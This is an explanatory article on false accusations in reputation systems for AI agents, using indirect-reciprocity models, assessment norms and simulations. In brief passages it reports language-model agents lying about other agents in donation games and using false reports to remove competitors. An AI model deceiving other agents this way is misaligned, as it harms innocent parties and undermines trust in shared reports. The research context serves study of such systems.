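# False reports and the right to answer in reputation systems for AI agents

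## How reputation lets strangers cooperate, and where reports come in

A reputation system collects reports of how its participants have behaved and passes them to others who must decide whom to trust. Online marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon run on such systems. AI agents, programs built on language models that act on someone's behalf, need them too, because an agent that buys a service or asks another agent for help will often deal with a counterpart it has never met and may never meet again. Reports from other agents can tell it how that counterpart has behaved, but they can also be false. An agent that falsely accuses a rival of cheating may lose nothing, while the rival loses partners who never saw what happened and may have no way to reply to them. The theory of how reputation sustains cooperation among strangers comes largely from evolutionary biology, and it includes a numerical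 estimate of how much false information a group can tolerate.

### The donation game

The theory's standard case is the donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Helping counts as cooperation, and refusing, which leaves both with nothing, counts as defection. If b = 3 and c = 1, two agents that each help when their turn comes end up with 2 apiece, while two that refuse end up with 0. Yet in any single meeting the donor is better off by 1 if it refuses.

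If the same two agents meet repeatedly, each can decide whether to help based on what the other did last time. This is called direct reciprocity. A donor that gives up 1 to get 3 back from the same partner gains on average only if the chance of that return is above one in three. If 1,000 agents pair off at random, the chance that an agent's next partner will be the same as its last is 1 in 999. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, say that theorists introduced indirect reciprocity because repeat meetings are rare. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those known to have helped others, so a donor's return comes from a third party.

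That third party has to know what the donor did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a donation game in which no pair meets twice and every agent cares only about its own payoff. If only the donor and the recipient see the donor's action, everyone refuses to donate in the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing). If everyone sees every action and the game has no known last round, cooperation can last if agents value a payoff in the next round at least c/b as much as the same payoff now (one third when b = 3 and c = 1). The same threshold holds when only the donor and the recipient see the action, but the recipient broadcasts a message about it and other agents act on the message.

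Zhu and colleagues then had eight language models from 2024 and 2025 play the game. Without messages, six never helped, GPT-4o Mini helped in 36% of rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped in 8%. With messages, every model helped in at least 60% of rounds, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode helped in all of them. Each figure averages only five runs, and some vary widely between runs, so the ranking of the models means little, but the jump from zero is harder to dismiss. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium with messages, though, because cooperation fails if donors ignore what they hear or if recipients all lie.

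### Image scoring and standing

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gave the field its simplest model. Every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point each time it helps and loses a point each time it refuses. A player's strategy is a threshold k, and it helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players who met about 2.5 times per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. From a random mix of strategies, only k = 0 remained after 166 generations. Players with this strategy help anyone whose score is not negative, including newcomers. When mutation kept bringing strategies back, the population cycled. Unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminating players, defectors then exploited the helpers, and discriminating players eventually drove out the defectors.

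In this version everyone knows every score. Nowak and Sigmund also tried a more realistic one, in which about ten onlookers saw each interaction and nobody else learned of it. Cooperative strategies then made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Direct observation works less well in larger groups because a smaller share of the group sees any one act. In a simplified version of the model, they showed that cooperation requires a player's chance of knowing its recipient's score to exceed c/b, which is one third with the numbers used here. A large group can reach that level only if its members tell one another what they have seen.

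Under image scoring, an agent that refuses a known cheat loses a point, just as it would for refusing an honest agent, and others may then refuse it in turn. An older rule, called standing, fixes this flaw: a donor loses its good name only by refusing a recipient in good standing. Nowak and Sigmund cite a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden for this rule. *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms* (2016) applies the idea to numerical scores, so that a refusal lowers the donor's score only if the recipient's reputation is at least as high as the donor's own.

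### Four assessment norms

An assessment norm is the rule observers use to decide whether a donor's action earns a good or bad reputation. The four norms studied most by theorists treat actions toward good recipients the same way but differ on actions toward bad recipients. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) sets them out as follows.

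| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Scoring is image scoring with only two values, good and bad. When the recipient is bad, simple standing rates the donor good whether it helps or refuses, while shunning rates it bad either way. Under stern judging, a donor is rated good only for helping good recipients and refusing bad ones.

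The last two columns matter when a bad reputation can come from a false report. Under simple standing and stern judging, agents can refuse to help a cheat and keep their good names. The same is true if the agent they refuse was falsely accused, because no one knows the accusation is false. Under stern judging and shunning, an agent that keeps helping the accused agent loses its own good name.

### Public and private assessment

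The table assumes that observers agree on who is good. They do under public assessment, where the whole group holds one opinion of each agent, as it would with a posted score. Under private assessment, agents keep their own opinions, which can drift apart.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show how one misreading can produce two bad reputations and a lasting disagreement. In their example, three agents begin with good opinions of one another. The second agent helps the first, but the third misreads the act and judges the second to be bad. The third then refuses to help the second, which is correct given its opinion of that agent. The other two still consider the second agent good, so they judge the third to be bad for refusing.

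How far this goes depends on which norm the group follows. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. Under simple standing, they disagree only if the donor refuses, since helping always earns a good reputation. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis supports this distinction. Both norms can maintain cooperation under public assessment. Under private assessment, stern judging fails at any error rate because errors accumulate until about half the group considers any given agent good, even a defector, and reputation no longer distinguishes between agents. Simple standing can still maintain cooperation, within limits on b/c that depend on the error rate.

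Talk is one way to bring opinions back into agreement. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, ran simulations in which each player kept a private list of reputations and made its own errors. The errors could destroy cooperation, and gossip restored it if players sampled one another's opinions often enough. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, treat private and public assessment as two ends of one scale. Their learning agents average their opinions with those of all agents within a set distance. Every opinion stays private when that distance is zero, and the whole group shares one opinion when it is unlimited, much as in a marketplace with central ratings.

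Wu and Silva note, however, that a group may converge on a wrong opinion. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta relate this danger to how many agents observe an act. If a single witness tells the rest what happened, any misjudgement it makes spreads to the whole group, whereas one agent's misjudgement affects few others when every agent watches for itself.

A report involves a reporter, which makes a claim about another agent's conduct; a target, the agent the claim is about; and an audience, the agents that did not see the conduct and rely on reports of it. Zhu and colleagues use a similar division into witness, actor and audience, but "reporter" is more accurate than "witness" because a reporter may have seen nothing. Reporters are also not always neutral bystanders. In the account of gossip in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), either a bystander or the recipient may comment on the donor, and a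 recipient has its own interest in what others think of the agent that helped or refused it.

### How accurate reputations must be

Let m be the chance that an agent receives the wrong reputation after acting as a donor. Ohtsuki and colleagues define q = 1 − 2m as the "social resolution", the group's ability to tell good from bad, and find that cooperation is stable only if

q > c/b.

A donor that helps a good recipient gets a good reputation with probability 1 − m, while one that refuses gets it only by error, with probability m. Helping therefore raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by (1 − m) − m, or 1 − 2m. Agents are recipients as often as they are donors, so a reputation is used once, on average, before the next donation replaces it, and a good one is then worth b. The donor therefore gains by helping if (1 − 2m) × b is more than c.

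With b = 3 and c = 1, q must exceed one third, so m must stay below one third. At m = 0.1, an agent that gives up 1 to help can expect 2.4 in return. At m = 0.3 it can expect 1.2, which is barely enough, and at m = 0.4 it can expect 0.6, so a self-interested agent stops helping. At m = 0.5, reputations are no more accurate than coin tosses. When the gains from cooperation are smaller, the information must be better. If b were 1.5, for example, m would have to stay below one sixth.

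The condition holds only where reputations are public, donors can only help or refuse, and refusing a bad recipient earns a good name, as under simple standing and stern judging. Even there, it is necessary but not sufficient, because a group in which everyone refuses is stable at any level of accuracy. Here q (the social resolution) measures how accurate a reputation is, whereas the quantity in Nowak and Sigmund's threshold measures how often an agent knows a reputation at all. Both must exceed c/b.

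A more serious limit here is that m is an average, so a system can pass the accuracy test and still ruin one agent. Suppose a lie permanently marks one agent in a group of 100 as bad, while every other reputation is correct. The error rate is 1%, far inside the safe range, and the group keeps cooperating. But the accused agent misses out on 3 each time a donor turns it away, and since nothing it does can improve its reputation, it has no reason to give up 1 to help anyone.

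### How reports go wrong

Four kinds of wrong information enter m in the same way. No agent causes a random error, such as a garbled message or a record filed under the wrong account. An honest mistake is a false claim that the reporter believes, perhaps because it saw a refusal but missed the fraud that provoked it. False praise and false accusations are claims that the reporter knows are untrue. False praise is meant to improve a bad agent's reputation, and a false accusation is meant to damage a good agent's.

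*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) classifies deliberate false reports by what a reporter says about agents it privately considers good and agents it considers bad. An honest reporter passes on both opinions unchanged. One that calls everyone good falsely praises the bad agents, one that calls everyone bad falsely accuses the good ones, and one that reverses every opinion does both. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, two colluding agents told both kinds of lie, praising each other and criticising everyone else.

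Errors occur at random, but a liar misinforms at every opportunity. Számadó and colleagues point out that honest agents may later repeat the lie in good faith. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared in almost every run in which lying strategies could spread.

The two lies also harm different agents. A donor that believes false praise loses 1 by helping an agent that helps no one. A donor that believes a false accusation saves 1 by refusing to help, and under simple standing or stern judging it also keeps its good reputation. The target bears the whole loss of 3. The donor's own payoff therefore gives it no reason to check the accusation, and the target, which has the strongest reason to correct it, is the agent the donor has just been told not to trust. An honest mistake about a good agent has the same effect, and the audience cannot tell it from a lie by the claim alone.

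### What a system's designer can vary

Anyone building a working system has to make several choices that the models leave open. One is who may report: only the parties to an interaction, any bystander, or anyone with an account, in which case a single party may file reports under many names. Another is whether agents lose anything by reporting. In the model that Számadó and colleagues use, they lose nothing, whether the report is true or false. A third is whether someone must check reports before others act on them. This could be a central operator, a separate verifier, or each member of the audience, comparing a claim with its own experience. Zhu and colleagues rely on the audience, with no guaranteed source of truth. The last choice is whether the target may answer. In the gossip rounds that Számadó and colleagues simulate, one agent asks another about a third and adopts the opinion it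 hears, and the third agent has no part in the exchange. A right to answer would let the third agent send a rebuttal to the same audience that received the accusation.

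## How a false accusation harms its target and then the whole group

Suppose an agent in good standing can expect 20 others to help it once each. With b = 3 and c = 1 again, it would receive 60. A rival then sends a single message falsely claiming that the agent cheated someone. The message reaches ten of the 20 donors, and eight of them believe it and refuse to help. The target loses 24 and the eight donors save 8 in total, so the group as a whole is 16 worse off.

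In general, if a share h of N donors hears the accusation and a share p of those donors believes it, the target loses N × h × p × b and the group loses N × h × p × (b − c). Halving either h or p halves both losses. If the reporter had posted the same claim where all 20 donors would read it, 16 would have refused, and the target would have lost 48 and the group 32.

The reporter's gain depends on where the refused help goes. In the donation game, nobody else receives it, so the lie earns the reporter nothing. In a market, the eight donors are customers who still want to buy, and some of them may turn to the reporter. If all eight do, the reporter collects the 24 that the target lost, the donors still spend their 8, and the group's total for the round is the same as it would have been without the lie. The group does better than in the donation game, but the reporter now has a reason to lie.

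### How the damage spreads

Twelve of the 20 donors still think well of the target, ten because they never heard the accusation and two because they did not believe it. They see the other eight refuse to help a good recipient, which is bad conduct under all four assessment norms (scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning). The eight that believed the accusation also judge the twelve that kept helping.

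Suppose all 20 donors share one norm, each sees how the others treated the target, and nobody makes a mistake. Each donor has an opinion of each of the other 19, which makes 380 opinions, all good before the accusation. The table shows how many turn bad.

| Norm | Bad opinions held by the 12 who trust the target | Bad opinions held by the 8 who believe the accusation | Total out of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
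| Simple standing | 96 | 0 | 96 (25%) |
| Scoring | 96 | 56 | 152 (40%) |
| Stern judging | 96 | 96 | 192 (51%) |
| Shunning | 96 | 152 | 248 (65%) |

The first column is the same under every rule, because each of the twelve helpers marks down all eight refusers. The rules differ in how the believers judge the others. Under simple standing, believers mark down no one, since a donor may treat a bad recipient as it likes. Under scoring, each believer marks down the other seven refusers, even though it refused for the same reason. Under stern judging, each believer marks down the twelve helpers, and the group splits into two camps that each think well only of their own members. Under shunning, each believer marks down all 19 others.

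Because of one lie about one agent, other agents whom the reporter never mentioned have therefore lost between 96 and 248 good opinions. If each bad opinion led to one refused donation, the group would lose a further 192 to 496, compared with 16 in the first round. These figures are rough, because real agents see only a fraction of one another's acts and can earn good opinions back. Still, the bad opinions spread in the same pattern as those caused by the single misreading in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's example. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, populations whose members judge from private observations may break into subgroups with little or no cooperation between them, much like the two camps under stern judging.

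Researchers call this problem the punishment dilemma. Pires (2025) explains in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* that agents without gossip struggle to agree on whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment, which leads to further disagreements. A donor that has heard an accusation rewards apparent cheating if it helps the accused agent, but if it refuses, agents that did not hear the accusation take the donor for a cheat.

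Theorists recommend gossip to bring opinions back into agreement, but spreading a false accusation more widely protects the donors who act on it and does more harm to the target. If all 20 donors hear the lie and believe it, they all refuse, and under simple standing or stern judging nobody thinks less of them for it, so the second round of damage never happens. But the target now loses all 60, and the group loses 40 instead of 16.

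### Adding an artificial agent

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, tested another way to ease the dilemma. They modelled 100 adaptive agents, which stand in for people and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Each agent always helps, always refuses, or helps only those it considers good. Opinions are private, observers misjudge 1% of acts, and 1% of attempts to help fail.

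Left to themselves, these agents hardly cooperated under simple standing, stern judging or shunning, even when b was far larger than c. Cooperation was higher under scoring, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation and so have less to disagree about, but it stayed below 65%. Under the other norms, agents gave defectors and cooperators similar reputations, so the discriminating agents could not target defectors when they refused to cooperate.

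Pires and Santos then added an artificial agent with a fixed strategy and varied how often the others met it. An agent that helped good partners and refused bad ones raised cooperation under all four norms. Under scoring and simple standing, a small share of interactions with it was enough. Under stern judging and shunning, a larger share was needed, and cooperation then jumped to nearly universal. An agent that always helped reduced cooperation under scoring and simple standing, and one that always refused reduced it in most cases.

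The discriminating agent helps because it deals directly with the others, and on a larger scale than any of them, so it can tell who cooperates. It then rewards cooperators and refuses defectors, which makes cooperation worthwhile. Agents do not always agree more as this happens. Under simple standing, they disagreed less as the artificial agent became more common, but under shunning they disagreed more, because most had started with bad reputations and some now gained good ones.

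Cooperation also depends on how observers judge the artificial agent. In the main runs, they judged it only by whether it helped. Pires and Santos base this choice on evidence that people judge machines by their actions and other people by their intentions. When observers judged the artificial agent by the same norm as everyone else, cooperation rose under simple standing and fell under shunning, where an agent that refuses to help a cheat loses its good reputation.

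This model contains no gossip or lies, so it doesn't show how a false accusation would affect the artificial agent. Two of its features still suggest a risk. Pires and Santos assume that all copies of the artificial agent share one opinion and make the same mistakes, and they find that the adaptive agents may stop discriminating and leave the judging to the artificial agent. If a liar misled the artificial agent, the target would lose every copy as a partner at once, and no copy would hold a different opinion that could correct the mistake.

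Their result for simple standing also conflicts with other work. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that simple standing can maintain cooperation despite private errors. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) reports the same for 400 agents on a ring, each dealing only with its neighbours. Simple standing still produced full cooperation over a wide range of conditions when errors became private instead of public. Under shunning, the same change reduced the highest level of cooperation from about 60% to 20%. Under stern judging, cooperation survived only with high benefits and few neighbours.

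The starting reputations probably explain much of the difference. Sasaki and colleagues gave every agent a good reputation at the start of each generation, while Pires and Santos let opinions settle before strategies changed. Under simple standing, a defector earns a good reputation by refusing a bad recipient and a bad one by refusing a good recipient, so in a population of defectors about half look good at any time. Cooperation may then be hard to start, even if it would last once established.

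### Getting a good name back

In these models, the reputation an agent earns from its latest act replaces its earlier one, so the damage from a lie need not be permanent. Under all four norms, an agent can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient. Under shunning, this is the only way. Helping a bad recipient also works under scoring, while refusing to help one also works under stern judging. Simple standing is the most forgiving norm, because any act except refusing to help a good recipient restores the agent's reputation.

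An accused agent can repair its reputation through good conduct only if it gets a chance to act. The donation game guarantees that chance, because donors are chosen at random. An AI agent that sells a service, however, can show good conduct only when another agent hires it. Agents that believe the accusation will not hire it, so they never see the conduct that might change their minds. Models based on the donation game therefore leave out one of the main ways an accusation can last.

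Believers must also see the good act or hear about it. With about ten onlookers per interaction, as in one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, each believer in a group of 100 would see about one act in ten. The target would therefore have to help an average of ten times to change a given believer's mind, and about 26 times to change the minds of all eight believers in the example. Until then, some of them would keep refusing to help it.

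The target's own opinions also make it harder for the target to regain its reputation. In the 20-donor example, the target thinks well of the twelve donors that helped it and badly of the eight that believed the lie and refused. If it follows stern judging, it will help the twelve and refuse the eight. But the eight think badly of the twelve and well of each other, so whenever the target follows the norm, they see it help a bad agent or refuse a good one, and they mark it down. The target could win them back by helping them, but then the twelve would mark it down for helping bad recipients.

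Under shunning, the only donor each believer thinks well of is itself, so the target can regain a believer's good opinion only by helping that believer directly. Under simple standing, the believers never marked down the twelve helpers, so they consider the target good again the first time they see it help one of those twelve. The target can lose its good reputation again by refusing to help one of the eight, but its next act of help restores it.

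Agents that keep helping the target risk their own reputations. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares the "leading eight", a set of norms that includes simple standing and stern judging, by how quickly opinions recover from a single disagreement. The key factor is how observers judge a good donor that helps a recipient with a bad reputation. After a false accusation, a good agent that still helps the target keeps its reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging. If reputations are public and the norm is stern judging, an agent that helps the target gives up 1 and then loses 3 when it next needs help itself. It loses nothing by refusing, so it does better by joining the boycott even if it knows the accusation is false.

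### When lying can spread

All this damage follows from one lie in an otherwise honest group. Számadó and colleagues studied what happens when lying is a strategy that can spread. They started from the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which each agent has a rule for helping, and also gave each agent one of the four speaking rules in their classification, one honest and three deceptive. Both the helping rules and the speaking rules could evolve.

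Each run had 100 agents. At the start, 80% spoke honestly and 80% followed a cooperative rule, while the rest had rules assigned at random. The cost c was 1, and b took 17 values from 1 to 5. Each norm had 100 runs per value of b, or 1,700 in total. Számadó and colleagues counted a run as a collapse if the original cooperative rule died out and cooperation fell below 5%. They also repeated the runs with 90% honest and cooperative agents at the start. For the two norms under which agents punished bad recipients, they also tested a harsher punishment. The table gives the number of runs in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations.

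| Norm | 80% honest at the start | 90% honest at the start | 80% honest, harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 | Not run |

In the standard version, cooperation survived in 187 of 6,800 runs, or just under 3%. Starting with more honest agents barely helped. Larger benefits delayed the collapse of cooperation under shunning and simple standing but made little difference under scoring. The effect was especially strong under simple standing, which failed as fast as stern judging when benefits were low but lasted at least as long as shunning when they were high. By the end, the most common rule among agents was never to help.

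These counts exaggerate the effect of lying in some respects. When b = 1, helping creates no gain, and the accuracy condition q > c/b would require q to exceed 1, which is impossible. At b = 1.25, agents could tolerate wrong reputations only up to 10% of the time. Some of the 1,700 runs therefore had little or no chance of sustaining cooperation, even without liars. The main results also lack matching runs in which everyone stays honest. The comparison is with earlier results from Ohtsuki and colleagues, who fixed the accuracy of reputations instead of letting it depend on the number of liars. The lack of honest runs matters most for stern judging, which fails under private assessment even when errors are accidental, unless agents compare opinions often enough.

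The ranking of the norms is also uncertain. Shunning did worst in the 20-donor example but nearly best here. Számadó and colleagues point out that under both shunning and simple standing, a donor's reputation does not depend on how it treats a bad recipient, and they think this makes the two norms less sensitive to false information. But the cooperative majority also treated bad recipients differently depending on the norm. It refused to help them under simple standing and stern judging, and punished them under shunning and scoring, giving up 1 to take 4 away. Punishment changed the course of the collapse, since agents often switched from it to another cooperative rule before selfish rules took over. Punishment cannot fully explain the ranking, because scoring also involved it and almost always failed, but the runs still do not isolate the effect of the norm. Since "survived" means only that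 cooperation had not collapsed, some of the surviving populations may have cooperated very little.

### Why honesty does not last

Számadó and colleagues' explanation matters more than the counts. In their model, speaking doesn't affect an agent's payoff. Honest agents therefore do no better than liars, and the share of liars changes at random, much as the share of a harmless mutation does in a small population. Cooperation can last only if the liars happen to die out while they are still rare. Otherwise their share eventually drifts high enough to push the error rate over the limit. The mix of speaking strategies at the end of the runs looked random, as this explanation predicts.

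Talk among honest agents has the opposite effect. When an agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen partner, a rare mistake usually disappears because most partners have the right opinion. Számadó and colleagues estimate that this takes about μN²/3 exchanges on average, where N is the size of the group and μ is the chance of a wrong reputation (the quantity m in the accuracy condition). With 100 agents and an error rate of 2%, that is about 67 exchanges, well within the time the model allows for talk.

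Liars that reverse every opinion undo this correction. If one agent in five does so, and a true statement passes from one randomly chosen agent to the next, the chance that it is still true is 80% after one retelling, 68% after two, 61% after three and 56% after four. When b = 3, cooperation requires an error rate below one third, so the statement is too unreliable by the third retelling. Számadó and colleagues also show that while such liars remain, the less common opinion tends to spread, whether true or false, so more talk prolongs the disagreement.

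### Does the collapse depend on free and untraceable lies?

Számadó and colleagues leave open that reputation can support cooperation, but they argue that honesty needs a cause outside the standard model. Honest communication can evolve, they say, when speakers and listeners share an interest, when signals carry a suitable cost, or when listeners can cross-check what they hear. The standard model excludes all three because it assumes that agents never meet the same partner again, that messages are free, and that the group is too large for anyone to follow what the others do.

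Changing what a liar gains or loses would make a large difference. A liar in this model gains nothing, so even a small penalty on lies alone would put liars at a disadvantage, provided it was large enough to outweigh chance in a group of 100. The model is therefore too pessimistic about systems that penalise liars. In markets where liars profit, it is too optimistic. If the reporter in the 20-donor example wins over all eight customers, a small penalty will not offset its gain of 24, and selection will favour lying instead of leaving its spread to chance. A charge on every report would not solve the problem either. Számadó and colleagues cite a study by Suzuki and Kimura in which any cost of building reputations, however small, prevented reputation systems from evolving.

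Lies in the model are also untraceable in practice, because a listener does not remember who supplied an opinion. Among people, a speaker takes more of a risk. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes that punishing someone through gossip takes little effort but is not safe, because the target may find out who spoke. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* adds that a person may get a bad reputation for gossiping, and treats how much dishonesty, and what kind, a reputation system can tolerate as an open question.

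Knowing who made a claim helps only if someone can check whether it was true. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) proposes voluntary checks as one way to keep gossip honest. Számadó and colleagues doubt that checking can solve the problem by itself, because an agent that checks a report and announces that it was false is making a new report, which others must decide whether to believe. This objection is strongest when the agents are all strangers and weaker when they already trust a common source, such as a payment record that both sides can inspect.

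Evidence about how often people lie in gossip is mixed. Laboratory experiments generally find that gossip increases cooperation, but Számadó and colleagues reply that the experiments in which people actually gossiped gave them no reason to lie. They point to field studies in which rivals often use gossip as a weapon. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, cite a study in which malicious gossip made up less than 5% of everyday conversation. Both findings can be true if people lie mainly about competitors, but then the low average would understate the risk to an agent that has competitors.

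In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, cooperation among language-model agents remained high even though the agents were free to lie and sometimes did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor that had refused to help, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor that had helped and advised others not to cooperate with it. The agents usually praised cooperation and criticised defection, so most of what they told one another was accurate.

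This is compatible with the simulations, because the simulated agents' speaking strategies changed over thousands of generations with nothing to keep them honest, whereas the language models came to the game with habits from their training. The game also did not replace models that spoke truthfully. Those habits may not hold when an agent can gain by lying. In another experiment, language-model agents used false reports to remove competitors.

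### Whom to believe

Agents in the model of Számadó and colleagues believe everything they hear. Over two decades, Mayuko Nakamaru and several co-authors have modeled more selective listeners, with differing results on whether selectivity is an advantage.

Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, simulated agents that meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each of 39 strategies combined a rule for playing with rules for starting and passing on rumours. The liars were defectors that claimed to be cooperative. A group of cooperative strategies called ADVISOR started rumours about defectors. The liars could not take over a population of ADVISOR agents, even though the same pair seldom met twice. But they could when accurate rumours were scarce and false ones spread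 quickly.

A more careful group, CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR, resisted the liars even then. Its typical members passed on rumours only from agents that had cooperated with them. Cooperative agents that relied on their own past experience failed under the same conditions, presumably because they rarely met the same partner again. These liars spread only false praise of themselves, however, so the results do not show how well the same precaution would protect the target of a false accusation.

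*A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (Seki and Nakamaru, 2016) adds rounds of gossip between games and includes several kinds of false information. More gossip was better for cooperation when nobody started false gossip, but an intermediate number of rounds worked best when some players were liars or biased gossipers. This fits the idea that some talk spreads useful information, but more talk gives false statements more chances to circulate. In the model, listeners who believed all gossip usually did better than those who ignored untrustworthy speakers.

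That second finding is hard to reconcile with CONDITIONAL_ADVISOR's success, and a newer model produces the opposite result. In *The evolution of cooperation when players privately evaluate others' reputations*, Fukuda and Nakamaru had agents form opinions from their own donation games and from gossip. Some defectors lied about everyone else, calling good agents bad and bad agents good, while claiming to be good themselves. Others called everyone good. Honest cooperators that prioritized gossip could beat truthful defectors, but could not win when the lying defectors were present. Cooperators that prioritized their own experience and ignored unreliable gossip could still win. They also succeeded under some conditions where agents that used only their own experience failed.

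The three models therefore give different results for both sources of information. Personal experience alone was not enough in the 2004 model or the newest one. Judging speakers by their record helped in those two models but usually hurt in the 2016 model. The models differ in their games, the lies they include and how listeners decide whom to trust, so the results cannot be attributed with certainty to any one of these differences.

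A likely reason is that filtering loses useful information, and this loss matters more in some settings than in others. An agent that ignores a bad speaker also misses the true things it says, and a cheat may report accurately on other cheats. Giardini and Vilone found an example when they allowed gossip only between agents that did not think badly of each other. Cooperation declined faster as agents lost the ability to choose their partners, and they concluded that defectors had been spreading useful information. False accusations add to the loss. If a liar has given an honest agent a bad reputation, a listener that ignores speakers with bad reputations will also ignore what that agent knows about the liar.

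### Wrongful exclusion and the group's interest

Giardini and Vilone offer the best evidence that a group can condemn some innocent agents and still sustain cooperation. In their simulations, about 200 agents played public goods games, in which members decide whether to contribute to a common benefit. Agents exchanged gossip and then chose some of their fellow group members by reputation. Sometimes a listener mistook a good reputation for a bad one, which could shut out a cooperator. In groups of four, cooperation survived this error at rates up to almost 50%. Mistaking a bad reputation for a good one did more damage because it let defectors into groups, and errors in both directions did the most damage. Giardini and Vilone suggest reversing the legal maxim *in dubio pro reo*, that doubt should favour the accused.

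They modeled random errors and left malicious gossip for later work. Random errors are spread across all cooperators, so each loses some partners and keeps others. A liar chooses one agent and can repeat the accusation, so a low average error rate does not protect the target. In the 20-donor example, only eight of the 420 opinions that the donors and the target hold of one another are wrong after the first round of gossip, but the target has already lost 40% of its income.

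## The case for leaving it to the audience to discount lies

In the 20-donor example, eight donors refused to help the target because of a single message. They had no other report to compare it with and knew nothing about who had sent it. One remedy is for audiences to be more skeptical. An agent that treats an accusation as evidence rather than fact can compare it with other reports, consider what the reporter has to gain and remember which reporters have misled it before. If most agents do this, a lie will change few opinions, and agents will disregard reports from known liars.

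A reputation system that leaves it to the audience to discount lies needs no central verifier, which would cost money and could make mistakes or take bribes. It also avoids the objection from Számadó and colleagues that a verifier's finding is only another report. And audiences can weigh complaints that a verifier would struggle to settle, such as a claim that an agent did careless work.

### What one accusation is worth

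Suppose one agent in ten is a defector. Reporters are honest but sometimes wrong. They accuse a defector with probability 0.8 and a cooperator with probability 0.1. If one reporter reports on each of 1,000 agents, they will accuse about 80 of the 100 defectors and 90 of the 900 cooperators. An accusation therefore raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 47% (80 out of 170), but an accused agent is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

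Now suppose a second reporter has dealt with the same agents separately. It accuses 64 of the 80 defectors and 9 of the 90 cooperators, so 88% of the agents accused twice are defectors. It clears the other 16 defectors and 81 cooperators, and among these the share of defectors falls to 16%. A second report therefore helps most of the agents that the first reporter accused by mistake.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 9, and each independent accusation multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. After n accusations and no favourable reports, the odds are

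8ⁿ to 9.

Three accusations bring the chance of guilt to 98%.

Even when nobody lies, an audience that boycotts agents after one accusation wrongly punishes 10% of cooperators. If it waits for accusations from two reporters, it wrongly punishes only 1%, but 36 of the 100 defectors escape instead of 20.

The calculation also holds only if the second reporter has its own evidence. If it only repeats the first report, the chance of guilt stays at 47%. If half of all second reporters copy the first and the other half judge for themselves, the chance of guilt after two accusations is 59%, but an audience that assumes the reports are independent will put it at 88%. A single party can also file both reports under different names, and the audience cannot correct for that unless it knows where the reports come from.

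### What the reporter stands to gain

The audience can also weigh a report by considering the reporter's motive. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* sets out when a reporter gains by lying. In its model, the target either always cooperates or always defects, and the reporter knows which. The audience believes whatever it hears and then deals with the target once.

The reporter has a stake in how well each of the other two does. A stake of 0.5 in the target means that the reporter gains half a unit for every unit the target gains. A rival has a negative stake, because the target's gains are its losses. If s_A and s_T are the reporter's stakes in the audience and the target, and E_A and E_T are their payoffs, the reporter receives

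s_A × E_A + s_T × E_T.

It tells the truth if the truth makes this sum larger than a lie would.

In a donation game, an honest report about a good target leads the audience to help, which costs the audience c and gives the target b. The reporter prefers the truth only if s_T × b is more than s_A × c, where s_T and s_A are its stakes in the target and the audience. A rival of the target with no stake in the audience therefore lies. Even a friend of the audience lies if it has no stake in the target, because the lie saves the audience the cost of helping. The model covers a single encounter, so it leaves out the good reputation the audience would have earned by helping.

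Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose a sale by a good seller is worth 3 to the seller and 2 to the customer. A rival whose stake in the seller is −0.5 loses 1.5 if the sale goes ahead. It will recommend the seller only if its stake in the customer is above 0.75, which is unlikely for a business that has never met the customer. The table gives the model's predictions for what a reporter will say about a good target.

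| The reporter's stakes | Trade that benefits both sides | Help that costs the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Gains when either gains | Tells the truth | Depends on the amounts |
| Gains with the audience, loses when the target gains | Depends on the amounts | Lies |
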